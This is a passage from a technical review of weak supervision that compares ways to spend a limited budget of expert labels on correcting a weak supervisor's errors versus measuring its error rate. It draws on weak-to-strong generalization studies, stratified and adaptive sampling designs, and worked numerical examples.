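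This experiment was an early direct test of how to combine weak and gold labels, but it didn't test correction. The gold-labeled items were separate from the weakly labeled ones, so no gold label replaced a wrong weak label. It also didn't involve slices.

The team in the running example should train one model on the gold labels alone, as a baseline, because it may not need the weak labels at all. With about a thousand gold labels, Mallen and Belrose's strong model no longer needed weak labels, and larger models needed even fewer gold labels to reach that point. On MMLU, 256 gold labels elicited most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3, but did not reliably do so for the smaller one. Mallen and Belrose warn that pretraining covers such benchmark tasks well, so a less familiar task may need more labels.

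### Relabeling suspicious items

Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, replaced doubtful labels. They had a budget of 12,000 crowdworker annotations for each of four language tasks. Under one plan, they labeled 12,000 items once each. Under the other, they labeled 10,000 items once, trained a model, and bought two more annotations for each of the 1,000 items whose labels looked most suspicious. They used the majority of the three annotations as the new label, so the new labels were not gold labels from experts.

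The best rule for choosing suspicious items was to pick those with the largest training loss. Its average score across model sizes was 0.1 to 0.7 points higher than that of the plan without relabeling, depending on the task. These gains are no larger than the typical variation between training runs, which ranged from 0.5 to 4.5 points. Even using the best available label for all 12,000 items improved the scores by only 0.5 to 1.5 points.

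For the one model tested this way, relabeling random items was worse than not relabeling in all four tasks. Each relabeled item used two annotations that could have gone to new items. The team doesn't face that trade-off because a weak supervisor has already labeled every item.

The sentiment task allows a comparison between the number of wrong labels found and the benefit to the model.

| How Chen and colleagues chose 1,000 items | Share with a wrong label | Score after retraining |
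|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin over the next-best label | 60.4% | 56.5 |
| Largest loss | 56.8% | 57.4 |
| Farthest from the average item with the same label | 46.6% | 57.1 |
| Lowest average confidence in the label | 19.0% | 56.6 |
| No relabeling, 2,000 more items | | 57.2 |

The rule that found the most wrong labels produced the lowest score, and a rule that found a third as many scored about the same. Scores on this task varied by about 1.5 points between runs, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. Still, the table shows no sign that finding more wrong labels leads to a better model.

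### Filtering instead of correcting

The main alternative to correcting doubtful weak labels is to discard them, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues do. On general-knowledge questions, training on their filtered weak labels worked nearly as well as training on gold labels, but their results on chess puzzles varied widely. The table shows the share of test puzzles solved by the largest student in each model family.

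| Training data | Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | OLMo2, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random puzzles, weak labels | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| Filtered puzzles, weak labels | 44.1% | 41.5% |
| Random puzzles, gold labels | 39.9% | 54.5% |

For Qwen3, filtering beat gold labels even though the weak supervisor solved only 6.9% of the puzzles. For OLMo2, filtering scored 13 points lower than gold labels.

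Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tested the effect of correcting labels after filtering. About 5% of the labels that passed the filter for Qwen3 disagreed with the gold label. Replacing them with gold labels lowered the accuracy of four students by 0.1 to 1.8 points, partly because a chess engine often rated the supervisor's "wrong" move above the official answer. The choice of puzzles mattered more than the last few wrong labels. The largest student scored 43.6% when trained with gold labels on the filtered puzzles and 39.9% when trained with gold labels on random ones.

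Filtering also requires expert labels, because the network that scores the weak labels has to learn from items with known answers, either from the same task or from a similar one. A team with only 1,000 gold labels and no similar labeled dataset would have to use some of those labels to train the filter.

#### When a filter removes a slice

Suppose a filter keeps only labels with at least an 80% chance of being right. If its scores reflect only whether an item belongs to the flagged slice, every item there scores 60%, and the filter removes all 10,000. If its scores also distinguish the half of the slice with a 10% error rate from the half with a 70% error rate, it keeps 5,000 items. The remaining data then has an error rate of 5.3%, compared with 5.0% when the whole slice is removed, but the strong model still has examples from the slice.

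A filter based on confidence keeps the items that the supervisor mislabels with high confidence, and the strong model can then learn those errors.

In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a weak model answer each mathematics question ten times and kept the questions on which its answers mostly agreed. As they made this filter stricter, counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% of the training data to 4.3%, and the average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. The strong model's accuracy rose at first, then dropped as the filter became stricter still.

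Shi and colleagues recovered some of the loss from discarding questions by having the newly trained strong model answer them and adding its most consistent answers to the training data. On grade-school problems, accuracy rose from 75.2% without a filter to 80.3% with one, and to 81.5% after these answers were added. Adding all the new answers, consistent or not, never improved accuracy and usually lowered it.

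There may be a limit to how much relabeling can help without gold labels. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) study a model in which each answer depends on a hidden concept, such as the type of task. Under their assumptions, training on weak labels leaves an error that more data cannot remove, even if the strong model refines those labels first.

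#### When losing part of a slice helps

Removing badly labeled items can also improve accuracy on the group they come from. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, used image datasets with a minority group, such as waterbirds photographed on land. A supervisor trained on few minority images labels that group badly. When they increased the minority's share of the images the supervisor labeled, the student's gain over the supervisor shrank.

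Their remedy is to train the student, keep the images on which it is most confident, and retrain on those with a loss function that limits the influence of wrong labels. The confident subset contains a smaller share of minority images. But in tests where half the images were from the minority, retraining on this subset gave better results for the worst-off group than retraining on everything. On three datasets, the gains were 8.6, 3.7 and 5.4 percentage points.

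The difference from the mathematics questions probably comes from how much the student can learn from the other items. A waterbird has the same shape on land as on water, so a student can learn to recognize it from the majority images. A student can learn much less about probability from arithmetic problems. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether the strong model can do without a slice. If accuracy in the flagged slice fell from 90% to 70%, overall accuracy would drop by only two points, and cleaner labels elsewhere could make up for that.

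### Training on an uneven gold set

With 800 gold labels in the slice and 200 elsewhere, the unweighted error rate is almost four times too high, because it depends directly on the mix of items. Training on the same uneven set may do no harm, because the model learns which answer goes with which features, and choosing items by their features doesn't change their correct answers. If the model can represent the right rule in both regions, having few labels outside the slice only makes it less precise there.

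Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models that can fit the true relationship. When such a model is trained on gold labels with the wrong mix of two groups, the mismatch adds error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of labels.

The argument fails when the model cannot tell whether a sentence comes from the slice. Suppose the correct answer for some kind of sentence is "yes" in 70% of cases in the slice and 20% elsewhere. If four-fifths of the training sentences of this kind are from the slice, "yes" is correct for 60% of them, and the model learns to answer "yes". In the whole dataset, where a tenth of these sentences are from the slice, "yes" is correct only 25% of the time.

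Weighting each label by the inverse of its sampling probability would restore the right mix. But the labels outside the slice would then count 36 times as much as those inside it, and the 1,000 gold labels would be about as informative for estimating an average as 246 equally weighted ones. Weighting is worth this loss of information when the model is simple, or when it must give accurate probabilities for the dataset as a whole. It may harm a large model with few labels, since Farquhar and colleagues, who derived the LURE weights, found that the bias from uneven selection can help such models.

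The team needs these weights when it trains the model on the gold set separately or counts gold labels more heavily than weak ones. Replacing weak labels with gold ones in the full dataset doesn't require them, because the mix of items stays the same.

Choosing training examples by the expert's verdict is riskier than choosing them by their features. Suppose the labels are yes-or-no and the team trains only on the 330 that the expert corrected, leaving out the 670 that the expert confirmed. Every training example then contradicts the weak supervisor. A strong model that has already learned to imitate the supervisor could learn to contradict it everywhere, including on the 95% of items outside the slice where it was right. Any separate round of training on the expert labels should therefore include the confirmed ones, even though they change nothing in the dataset.

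### Gold labels sent to suspicious regions

The team could combine filtering with correction by dropping every item in the slice that experts haven't checked. The strong model would then train on 1,000 correctly labeled items from the slice instead of 10,000 with a 40% error rate, and wrong labels would no longer outnumber the corrections.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes something close to this for preference data, where each label records which of two responses is better. A language model labels all the pairs, and a reward model, which scores responses, trains on those labels. A pair is suspicious if the reward model scores the labeled winner only slightly above the loser, or below it. People label some of the suspicious pairs, and the next reward model trains on these human labels together with the machine labels most likely to be right.

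On a chat dataset and a summarization dataset, the method matched the quality of full human labeling with 6% to 7% of the human effort. Models trained on the resulting data outperformed those trained on fully human-labeled data.

It is hard to tell how much of that success came from the human corrections, because the method also reverses the most suspicious labels without human review and selects which machine labels to keep. Xu and colleagues also rank pairs by reward margin instead of finding slices that share a feature, and their share of human labels is at least six times what the team in the running example can afford.

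Apparently no one has published an experiment that adds gold labels in slices where the weak supervisor is suspected to be wrong, then reports the strong model's accuracy both overall and within those slices. Such an experiment would train three strong models with the same initial set of weak labels and the same number of gold labels. The first would get gold labels on randomly chosen examples, the second on examples in the suspected slices, and the third on examples in those slices after the weak labels there were dropped.

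Testing the models would also take many gold labels. Reliably distinguishing 80% accuracy from 85% in a slice could take about 900 test items from that slice, nearly the team's whole budget. Researchers could avoid collecting these labels by using a fully labeled benchmark and hiding most of its labels during training.

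## Can the same labels serve both correction and measurement?

The same labels can serve both purposes as long as the team knows each item's sampling probability and keeps all of them above zero. Weighting the labels then removes the bias from oversampling the flagged slice, but targeting increases the variance of the estimate because fewer labels represent the other nine-tenths of the dataset. The table shows this effect for the running example, and its last column gives the size of a plain random sample that would be equally precise.

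| Labels in the slice | Labels elsewhere | Errors found | Standard error | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 120 | 0.78 points | 1,290 |
| 500 | 500 | 225 | 0.90 points | 950 |
| 800 | 200 | 330 | 1.40 points | 400 |
| 950 | 50 | 383 | 2.78 points | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 400 | no estimate | none |
| Uniform sampling (about 100) | about 900 | 85 | 0.88 points | 1,000 |

Half the budget can go to the slice with little loss of precision. Compared with uniform sampling, the even split finds 140 more errors and raises the standard error by only 0.02 points. Having 500 labels outside the slice instead of 900 reduces precision, but setting the number of labels in each stratum in advance makes up for most of the loss by removing the uncertainty about how many sampled items fall in the slice.

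After that, the standard error climbs quickly, while each label the team moves into the slice still finds 0.35 more errors on average. Going from 500 to 800 labels in the slice finds 105 more errors and adds half a point to the standard error. Moving another 150 labels finds about 53 more errors and doubles the standard error.

The even split is a worse tradeoff when the slice is small. If the slice had 1,000 items instead of 10,000, with the same two error rates, an even split would still find about 225 errors, compared with 54 for uniform sampling. But its standard error would be 0.97 points, compared with 0.71 for uniform sampling, because half the labels would come from 1% of the dataset. A random sample of about 540 items would give the same precision.

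Oversampling the slice is worse still when the flag is wrong. If the slice has the same 5% error rate as everything else, both designs find 50 errors, but the even split has a standard error of 0.88 points instead of 0.69. With 800 labels in the slice, it would be 1.39. It is therefore worth using 40 labels to check that the slice has a higher error rate before committing hundreds. The team should leave those 40 out of the estimate or fix their weight in advance, to avoid the bias from reusing pilot labels.

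### Three designs

The simplest design uses separate labels for correction and measurement. The team draws 500 items at random from the whole dataset as an audit sample, and another 500 from the slice for correction. Experts find about 243 errors across the two samples. The team estimates the dataset's error rate from the audit sample alone, with a standard error of 1.25 percentage points.

That estimate leaves out half the labels. About 50 of the audit items fall in the slice and 450 outside it. The team could first weight these two groups by their known shares of the dataset, which lowers the standard error to about 1.16. Adding the 500 correction labels to the slice's group lowers it to 0.95. The result is in effect a stratified sample with 550 labels in the slice and 450 elsewhere, and pooling the labels reduces the standard error as much as about 370 extra random labels would.

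The US Internal Revenue Service audits roughly 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. To collect money, it separately audits returns that look suspicious, and it leaves those results out of the estimate. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) asked in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and simulated different ways of choosing which returns to audit.

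Adaptive Bin Sampling can automatically select a few of the highest-risk tax returns. It groups the rest into strata by predicted risk, picks a stratum with a probability that rises with its average risk, and draws a return at random from it. An adjustable setting controls how strongly the draws favor high risk. Because every return has a known chance of selection, Horvitz–Thompson weights make the estimate unbiased. The method recovered about as much money as the methods it was compared with, but its estimates had a higher variance.

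The main competing method audited the returns with the highest predicted amounts and used the model to estimate the rest. Its estimates had low variance but substantial bias. Adding even a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias, but without a guarantee of eliminating it. Henderson and colleagues consider the lack of a guarantee unacceptable for many public uses, and the same objection applies to using a surrogate to estimate a weak supervisor's error rate.

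#### A minimum quota outside the slice

A team that knows how precise its estimate must be can work backward to the number of labels it needs outside the slice. If $s$ is the largest acceptable standard error, the variance formula for a stratified sample gives

$$n_{\text{out}} \ge \frac{W_{\text{out}}^2\,\sigma_{\text{out}}^2}{s^2 - W_{\text{in}}^2\,\sigma_{\text{in}}^2/n_{\text{in}}}.$$

In the running example, a standard error of one percentage point requires about 400 labels from outside the slice. The other 600 can go to the slice, and the team finds 260 errors. The slice's term in the denominator is tiny, so a wrong guess about its error rate hardly matters. But if the error rate in the rest of the dataset were 10% instead of 5%, the same 400 labels would give a standard error of nearly 1.4 points.

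The quota also makes adaptive search safer. Suppose the flagged tenth of the dataset is split into ten slices, and the team uses Thompson sampling to shift labels toward the slices with the highest correction yield. This would bias the unadjusted error rates within those slices, but an average bias of two percentage points would move the overall estimate by only 0.2 points, as long as the labels outside the flagged tenth come from a fixed random sample. The team could remove the remaining bias by setting aside a few random labels per slice and using only those for measurement.

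#### A targeted rule mixed with uniform sampling

Fixed quotas are awkward when slices overlap or the ranking of suspicious items changes as labels come in. A mixed rule instead makes each draw uniformly from the dataset with probability $1-\alpha$ and by the targeted rule with probability $\alpha$. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses such a rule. As in active testing, the weighted estimate stays unbiased and the uniform share caps the weights, here at $1/(1-\alpha)$.

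With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a targeted rule that draws from the flagged slice, an item in the slice is 5.5 times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling, and an item elsewhere is half as likely. This should give 550 labels in the slice, 243 errors found and a standard error of 0.95 points, the same as for the pooled audit design. No single error can move the estimate by more than 0.2 points.

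The cap holds however bad the targeted rule is. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a paper on language models as labelers of online conversation, derives a similar limit for estimates that start from predictions and correct them with sampled labels. If every item's chance of being sampled is at least a fraction $\delta$ of its chance under uniform sampling, the variance is at most about $1/\delta$ times that of uniform sampling with the same predictions. At $\delta = 0.5$, the standard error can grow by at most about 41%.

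This guarantee depends on how the targeted and uniform probabilities are mixed. Li and colleagues, who introduced robust sampling, allow either a straight average or the geometric path described earlier. If the targeted rule gives an item a ten-thousandth of its uniform chance, the item has about a hundredth of that chance halfway along the geometric path, so an error there would count roughly a hundred times as much as under uniform sampling. With a straight average, it would count at most twice as much.

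### What is a correction worth in precision?

None of these designs determines how many corrections the team should give up for a better estimate. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (Lin, Ham and Bojinov, 2026) studies that trade-off for experiments that compare several treatments, or "arms". It starts with the narrower question of whether adapting the sample helps measurement at all, after accounting for what is lost in learning the right split.

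They compare adaptive sampling with giving every arm the same number of observations, and add up the squared errors of the arms' estimated averages. A pilot of $N_1$ observations comes first, spread evenly over $K$ arms, and $N_2$ adaptive observations follow. Adapting does at least as well as equal sampling exactly when

$$\frac{1}{N_2}\sum_{t>N_1}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{D}_t + \mathcal{B}_t\big] \;\le\; K\sum_i \sigma_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i \sigma_i\Big)^2 .$$

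The right side is what a perfect split would save, and it is zero when all the standard deviations are equal. On the left, $\mathcal{D}_t$ measures how far the split at step $t$ is from the perfect one, and $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the extra noise from weighting observations around an imprecise pilot average.

A short pilot can reduce the total squared error when one arm is much noisier than the others. In a simulation with 500 observations and four arms, where one arm had five times the standard deviation of the rest, a pilot of 12 observations lowered the error by 12% and a pilot of 20 lowered it by 30%, but a pilot of 8 observations more than doubled it. With standard deviations of 3, 3, 3 and 4, the pilot would need 260 observations to avoid increasing the error, and a perfect split of observations across the arms would lower it by less than 2%.

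These thresholds assume bell-shaped data. For the two regions in the running example, the formula gives a pilot of only 12 labels, six in each region. But six labels from a region with a 5% error rate show no errors 74% of the time, and the rule would then assign no more labels to that region, which makes up nine-tenths of the dataset.

Using the unweighted sum of errors also changes the best split. To minimize that sum when estimating each region's error rate, the team would use the split that is best for comparing the two rates, which puts about 690 labels in the slice. This split also suits correction, because the team would find about 290 errors. The overall standard error would be 1.13 points. Measurement and correction therefore conflict much less for a team that wants to know how bad the slice is than for one that wants a single figure for the dataset.

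#### The joint objective

For the trade itself, Lin and colleagues minimize

$$\mathcal{J} = \lambda \sum_i \text{RMSE}_i + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\text{regret}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations, $\text{RMSE}_i$ is the typical error of the estimate for arm $i$, and $\lambda$ is the importance of measurement. Regret is the reward lost by not always choosing the best arm. For label correction, the best arm is the slice with the highest yield, and regret is the number of corrections missed. Every label outside the flagged slice misses 0.35 corrections on average. The even split therefore misses 175 of the 400 corrections that a pure search would make, and Neyman allocation misses 280.

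Equal weights favor correction, because with 1,000 labels they treat one percentage point of overall standard error as equivalent to only ten missed corrections. The best split under those weights leaves about 45 labels outside the slice, and the overall standard error is nearly three points. The team does better to decide directly how many corrections one point of standard error is worth. At about 100 corrections per point, the best split is close to 800 labels in the slice and 200 elsewhere, and at about 440 the even split is best.

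Lin and colleagues also find that, when the variances and yields are known, the best number of labels for each inferior arm grows in proportion to $n^{2/3}$, where $n$ is the budget. With eight times the budget, the team would buy about four times as many labels outside the slice, so the share of labels bought there would halve.

The paper's simplest method for unknown variances and yields explores at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$, choosing an arm uniformly at random. Otherwise, it follows a standard reward-seeking rule such as Thompson sampling. About 150 of the first 1,000 labels would go to exploration. The paper proves that joint loss shrinks at the best possible rate under both this method and a more elaborate one that repeatedly solves for the best split using current estimates.

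The shared rate does not mean similar results at realistic budgets. The table shows a simulation with eight arms, 1,000 observations and equal weights.

| Method | Summed error | Average regret | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed split, everything known | 1.99 | 0.77 | 1.38 |
| Repeatedly solving for the split | 1.89 | 1.01 | 1.45 |
| Exploring with probability $t^{-1/3}$ | 3.10 | 0.45 | 1.78 |
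| Equal numbers per arm | 1.79 | 1.75 | 1.77 |

The simple method missed far less reward than equal sampling, but its measurements were so much less accurate that its joint loss was no better. It did well in another simulation where one arm was clearly the best. A team with one confirmed slice and a known price doesn't need any of these methods, because it can calculate the split from the variance formula. The methods might help a team that has many flagged slices and can get verdicts one at a time.

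### One model for estimation and search

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a single Gaussian process both to estimate how often an AI model fails and to search for its failures. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a score for every input, along with the uncertainty of that prediction, and assumes that related inputs have related scores. *ProEval* learns which inputs are related from earlier evaluations of other models, or from text embeddings.

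After each new result, ProEval updates its predictions for all the inputs and averages them to estimate the failure rate. To improve that estimate, it tests the input that would most reduce uncertainty about the average. To find failures, it tests the input with the most uncertain score among those likely enough to fail.

Given other models' results on the same questions, ProEval had a smaller error than random sampling on all nine datasets when Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested on 1% of each benchmark. On a set of law questions, its estimate was off by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for random sampling. In separate runs that searched a fixed pool for failures, 48% of ProEval's picks on a reasoning benchmark were failures, compared with 17% of random picks. On grade-school mathematics, the figures were 30% and 7%.

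A team using weak supervision would rarely know which items earlier models got wrong, because it would need correct labels for those items, and with those labels it would have no use for a weak supervisor. The test closest to this situation used benchmarks with no earlier results, where ProEval had to rely on text embeddings. It beat random sampling on six of nine datasets, but on one it was off by 26 points, compared with 10 for random sampling. ProEval chooses items deterministically, so each of its figures is a single result, not an average over repeated samples.

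Huang and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased when all the earlier models have results on the same questions, but "unbiased" has a different meaning here than in random sampling. The proof assumes that the new model's scores come from the same Gaussian process as those of the earlier models, so errors cancel on average over the models that this process could produce. Suppose half of all weak supervisors have a 2% error rate outside the flagged slice and half have 8%. An estimate of 5% for every supervisor would be unbiased in this sense but wrong by three percentage points every time. Random sampling guarantees that errors cancel on average over repeated samples for the one supervisor the team has, whatever its errors look like.

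The assumption can fail. When Huang and colleagues built the prior from poorly matched models, the estimation error rose by as much as 100 times. As a safeguard, they group models by their results on other benchmarks and give no estimate if the new model's group has fewer than three members. An unusual weak supervisor, such as a set of keyword rules, could easily end up in a group that small.

ProEval uses the same model for both tasks, but Huang and colleagues test them in separate runs. The paper does not show how accurate the estimate is when it relies on items chosen by the failure search, which a team with one budget would need to know.

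### Searches without sampling probabilities

Many good methods for finding errors do not try to measure how common those errors are. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) look for failures of robots and self-driving software with the help of a cheap stand-in such as a simulator. Their method shortlists scenarios unlike those already tested, keeps the ones it predicts will fail, sorts them into clusters and tests the scenario nearest the center of each cluster. It found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other active methods. They state that estimating an overall failure rate is not their goal, and because the method picks scenarios by rule, there are no selection probabilities that could be used to weight the results.

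Their tests also show a trade-off between finding more failures and finding more varied ones. On a driving dataset, the full method found failures in 24% of its tests. A version with neither the preference for new scenarios nor the clustering found them in 32%, but its failures were less varied, with a spread score of 0.48 compared with 0.78 for the full method. It also found fewer of the most severe failures. For label correction, the narrower search would suit a team that already knows its bad slice, while the broader one would suit a team that suspects there are others.

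Such a search can still share a budget with measurement if the team runs it first and then audits a random sample of the remaining items. Suppose a ranking picks 500 items, of which 350 have wrong labels, and the other 99,500 items contain 8,150 errors. A random sample of 500 from those remaining items would find about 41 errors, bringing the total found to about 391. The sample would put the error rate among the remaining items at about 8.2%, with a standard error of 1.2 points. Adding back the 350 known errors gives an estimate of 8.5% for the supervisor's original error rate. This estimate is unbiased whatever rule the search followed, provided the search ended before the audit began.

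The error rate of what is left after correction is often the more useful number. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) focuses on estimating a similar quantity, the probability of a failure not already in the testers' log. It uses inverse-probability weights so that testers can keep adjusting their search while they estimate this probability. It also covers the case where a cheap labeler decides what counts as a failure and people audit only some of its decisions.

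### Finding errors and certifying accuracy

The drawback of targeting is easier to see when the team has to show that the weak supervisor exceeds a threshold, such as 90% accuracy, rather than estimate its accuracy. If the supervisor is 91.5% accurate and the team has 1,000 labels, putting 200 in the slice and 800 elsewhere gives it, by a normal approximation, a 61% chance of showing with 95% confidence that accuracy exceeds 90%. The chance falls to 51% with an even split and 28% with 800 labels in the slice.

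Asiaee tested this directly in interpretability research, on claims that a simplified version of a neural network behaves like the original when someone alters its internal activations. Fidelity is the share of tests on which the two networks agree. One sampler chose tests at random. The others drew 70% of their tests at random and targeted the remaining 30%, using either a fixed rule based on the network's weights or a rule that updated on past failures. The table gives the median number of tests over five runs.

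| Task | Random | Static rule | History-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that a poor version is below 70% | 88 | 201 | 118 |
| Show that a good version is at least 90% | 1,217 | 1,708 | 3,800 |

Asiaee describes the first task as finding failures, and the history-based rule beat the static one in every run of that task. But the task was to rule out a level of fidelity, not to collect as many failures as possible, and random sampling had the lowest median there too. On the second task, where the true fidelity was about 92%, the history-based rule needed three times as many tests as random sampling. The size of that gap is uncertain because there were only five runs and the middle half of the history-based results ranged from 806 to 4,031 tests.

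It makes sense, however, that targeting increases the number of tests needed for certification. Showing that errors are rare takes evidence from ordinary items, and a targeted rule tests fewer of those and gives each more weight. In a further test with the static rule, certifying 90% took a median of 64 tests with no targeting, 121 with 30% targeting and 255 with 70%. A team that has to certify a level should therefore use mostly random labels for certification and targeted ones for corrections.

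### When to keep a separate audit sample

A separate audit sample costs the team in the running example about 0.3 points of precision. Several circumstances make that a fair price.

Experts may label differently for correction than for measurement. Showing them the weak label can speed up correction, but it pulls their verdicts toward that label, which would bias a measurement. The tax service's audits differ in a similar way, with random audits covering almost every line of a return and targeted audits looking at specific issues. If the labels in the slice come from a quicker or less independent check than those in the audit sample, pooling them mixes different standards.

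Pooling also gains little when the slice is small. For the 1,000-item slice, adding the slice labels to an audit of 500 lowers the standard error only from 1.01 points to 0.97, which hardly justifies the extra bookkeeping.

Another reason to use a plain random sample is that it needs no log of sampling probabilities. The weights for a targeted sample are only as accurate as that log, which can be wrong if experts skip hard items or a slice changes halfway through. Others can also reuse a random sample later for unplanned questions, such as how accurate a second weak supervisor is.

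If none of this applies, labeling a fixed number of examples inside the slice and a fixed number outside it is about as simple as drawing an audit sample, and it uses every label.

### Reporting accuracy after correction

Suppose the team splits its labels evenly, estimates the supervisor's error rate at 8.5% with a standard error of 0.90 points, and corrects the 225 wrong labels it found. This removes exactly 225 errors from the dataset, so the team subtracts 0.225 points and reports an error rate of 8.3% for the corrected dataset. The standard error stays at 0.90 points because the true rate and the estimate fall by the same known amount.

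The corrected dataset's accuracy is much less certain than the gain from correction, with a 95% interval from about 90% to 93.5%. The supervisor's own accuracy is still 91.5%.

Subtraction is accurate only if the experts are right. If they mislabel 3% of items, the net gain falls from 225 corrections to about 195. Sending the changed labels to a second expert before applying them would catch many of these mistakes and require far fewer expert labels than checking all 1,000 items again.

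A corrector that relabels the whole slice changes thousands of labels that no expert has checked, so the team has to estimate its effect from gold labels held out from its training.

Suppose the team uses 400 of its 500 labels in the slice to train the corrector and holds back 100 at random. The held-back labels estimate the slice's new error rate, and the 500 labels outside the slice still apply because the corrector changed nothing there:

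$$0.1 \times 0.15 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.06.$$

The standard error is 0.95 points. The 100 held-back labels contribute little to it because the slice is only a tenth of the dataset. If the team tried several correctors on those labels and kept the best, it would need fresh labels to evaluate it, for the same reason that a slice picked for its high error rate needs fresh labels to confirm that rate.

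The held-back labels can also measure the improvement, since each one shows whether the old label was right and whether the new one is. The region outside the slice doesn't affect this comparison. In the example, the corrector lowers the dataset's error rate by 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 0.6. The team can be confident that the corrector helped but less sure how accurate the dataset now is. Reporting both the improvement and the current accuracy with their standard errors lets readers see how certain each figure is.
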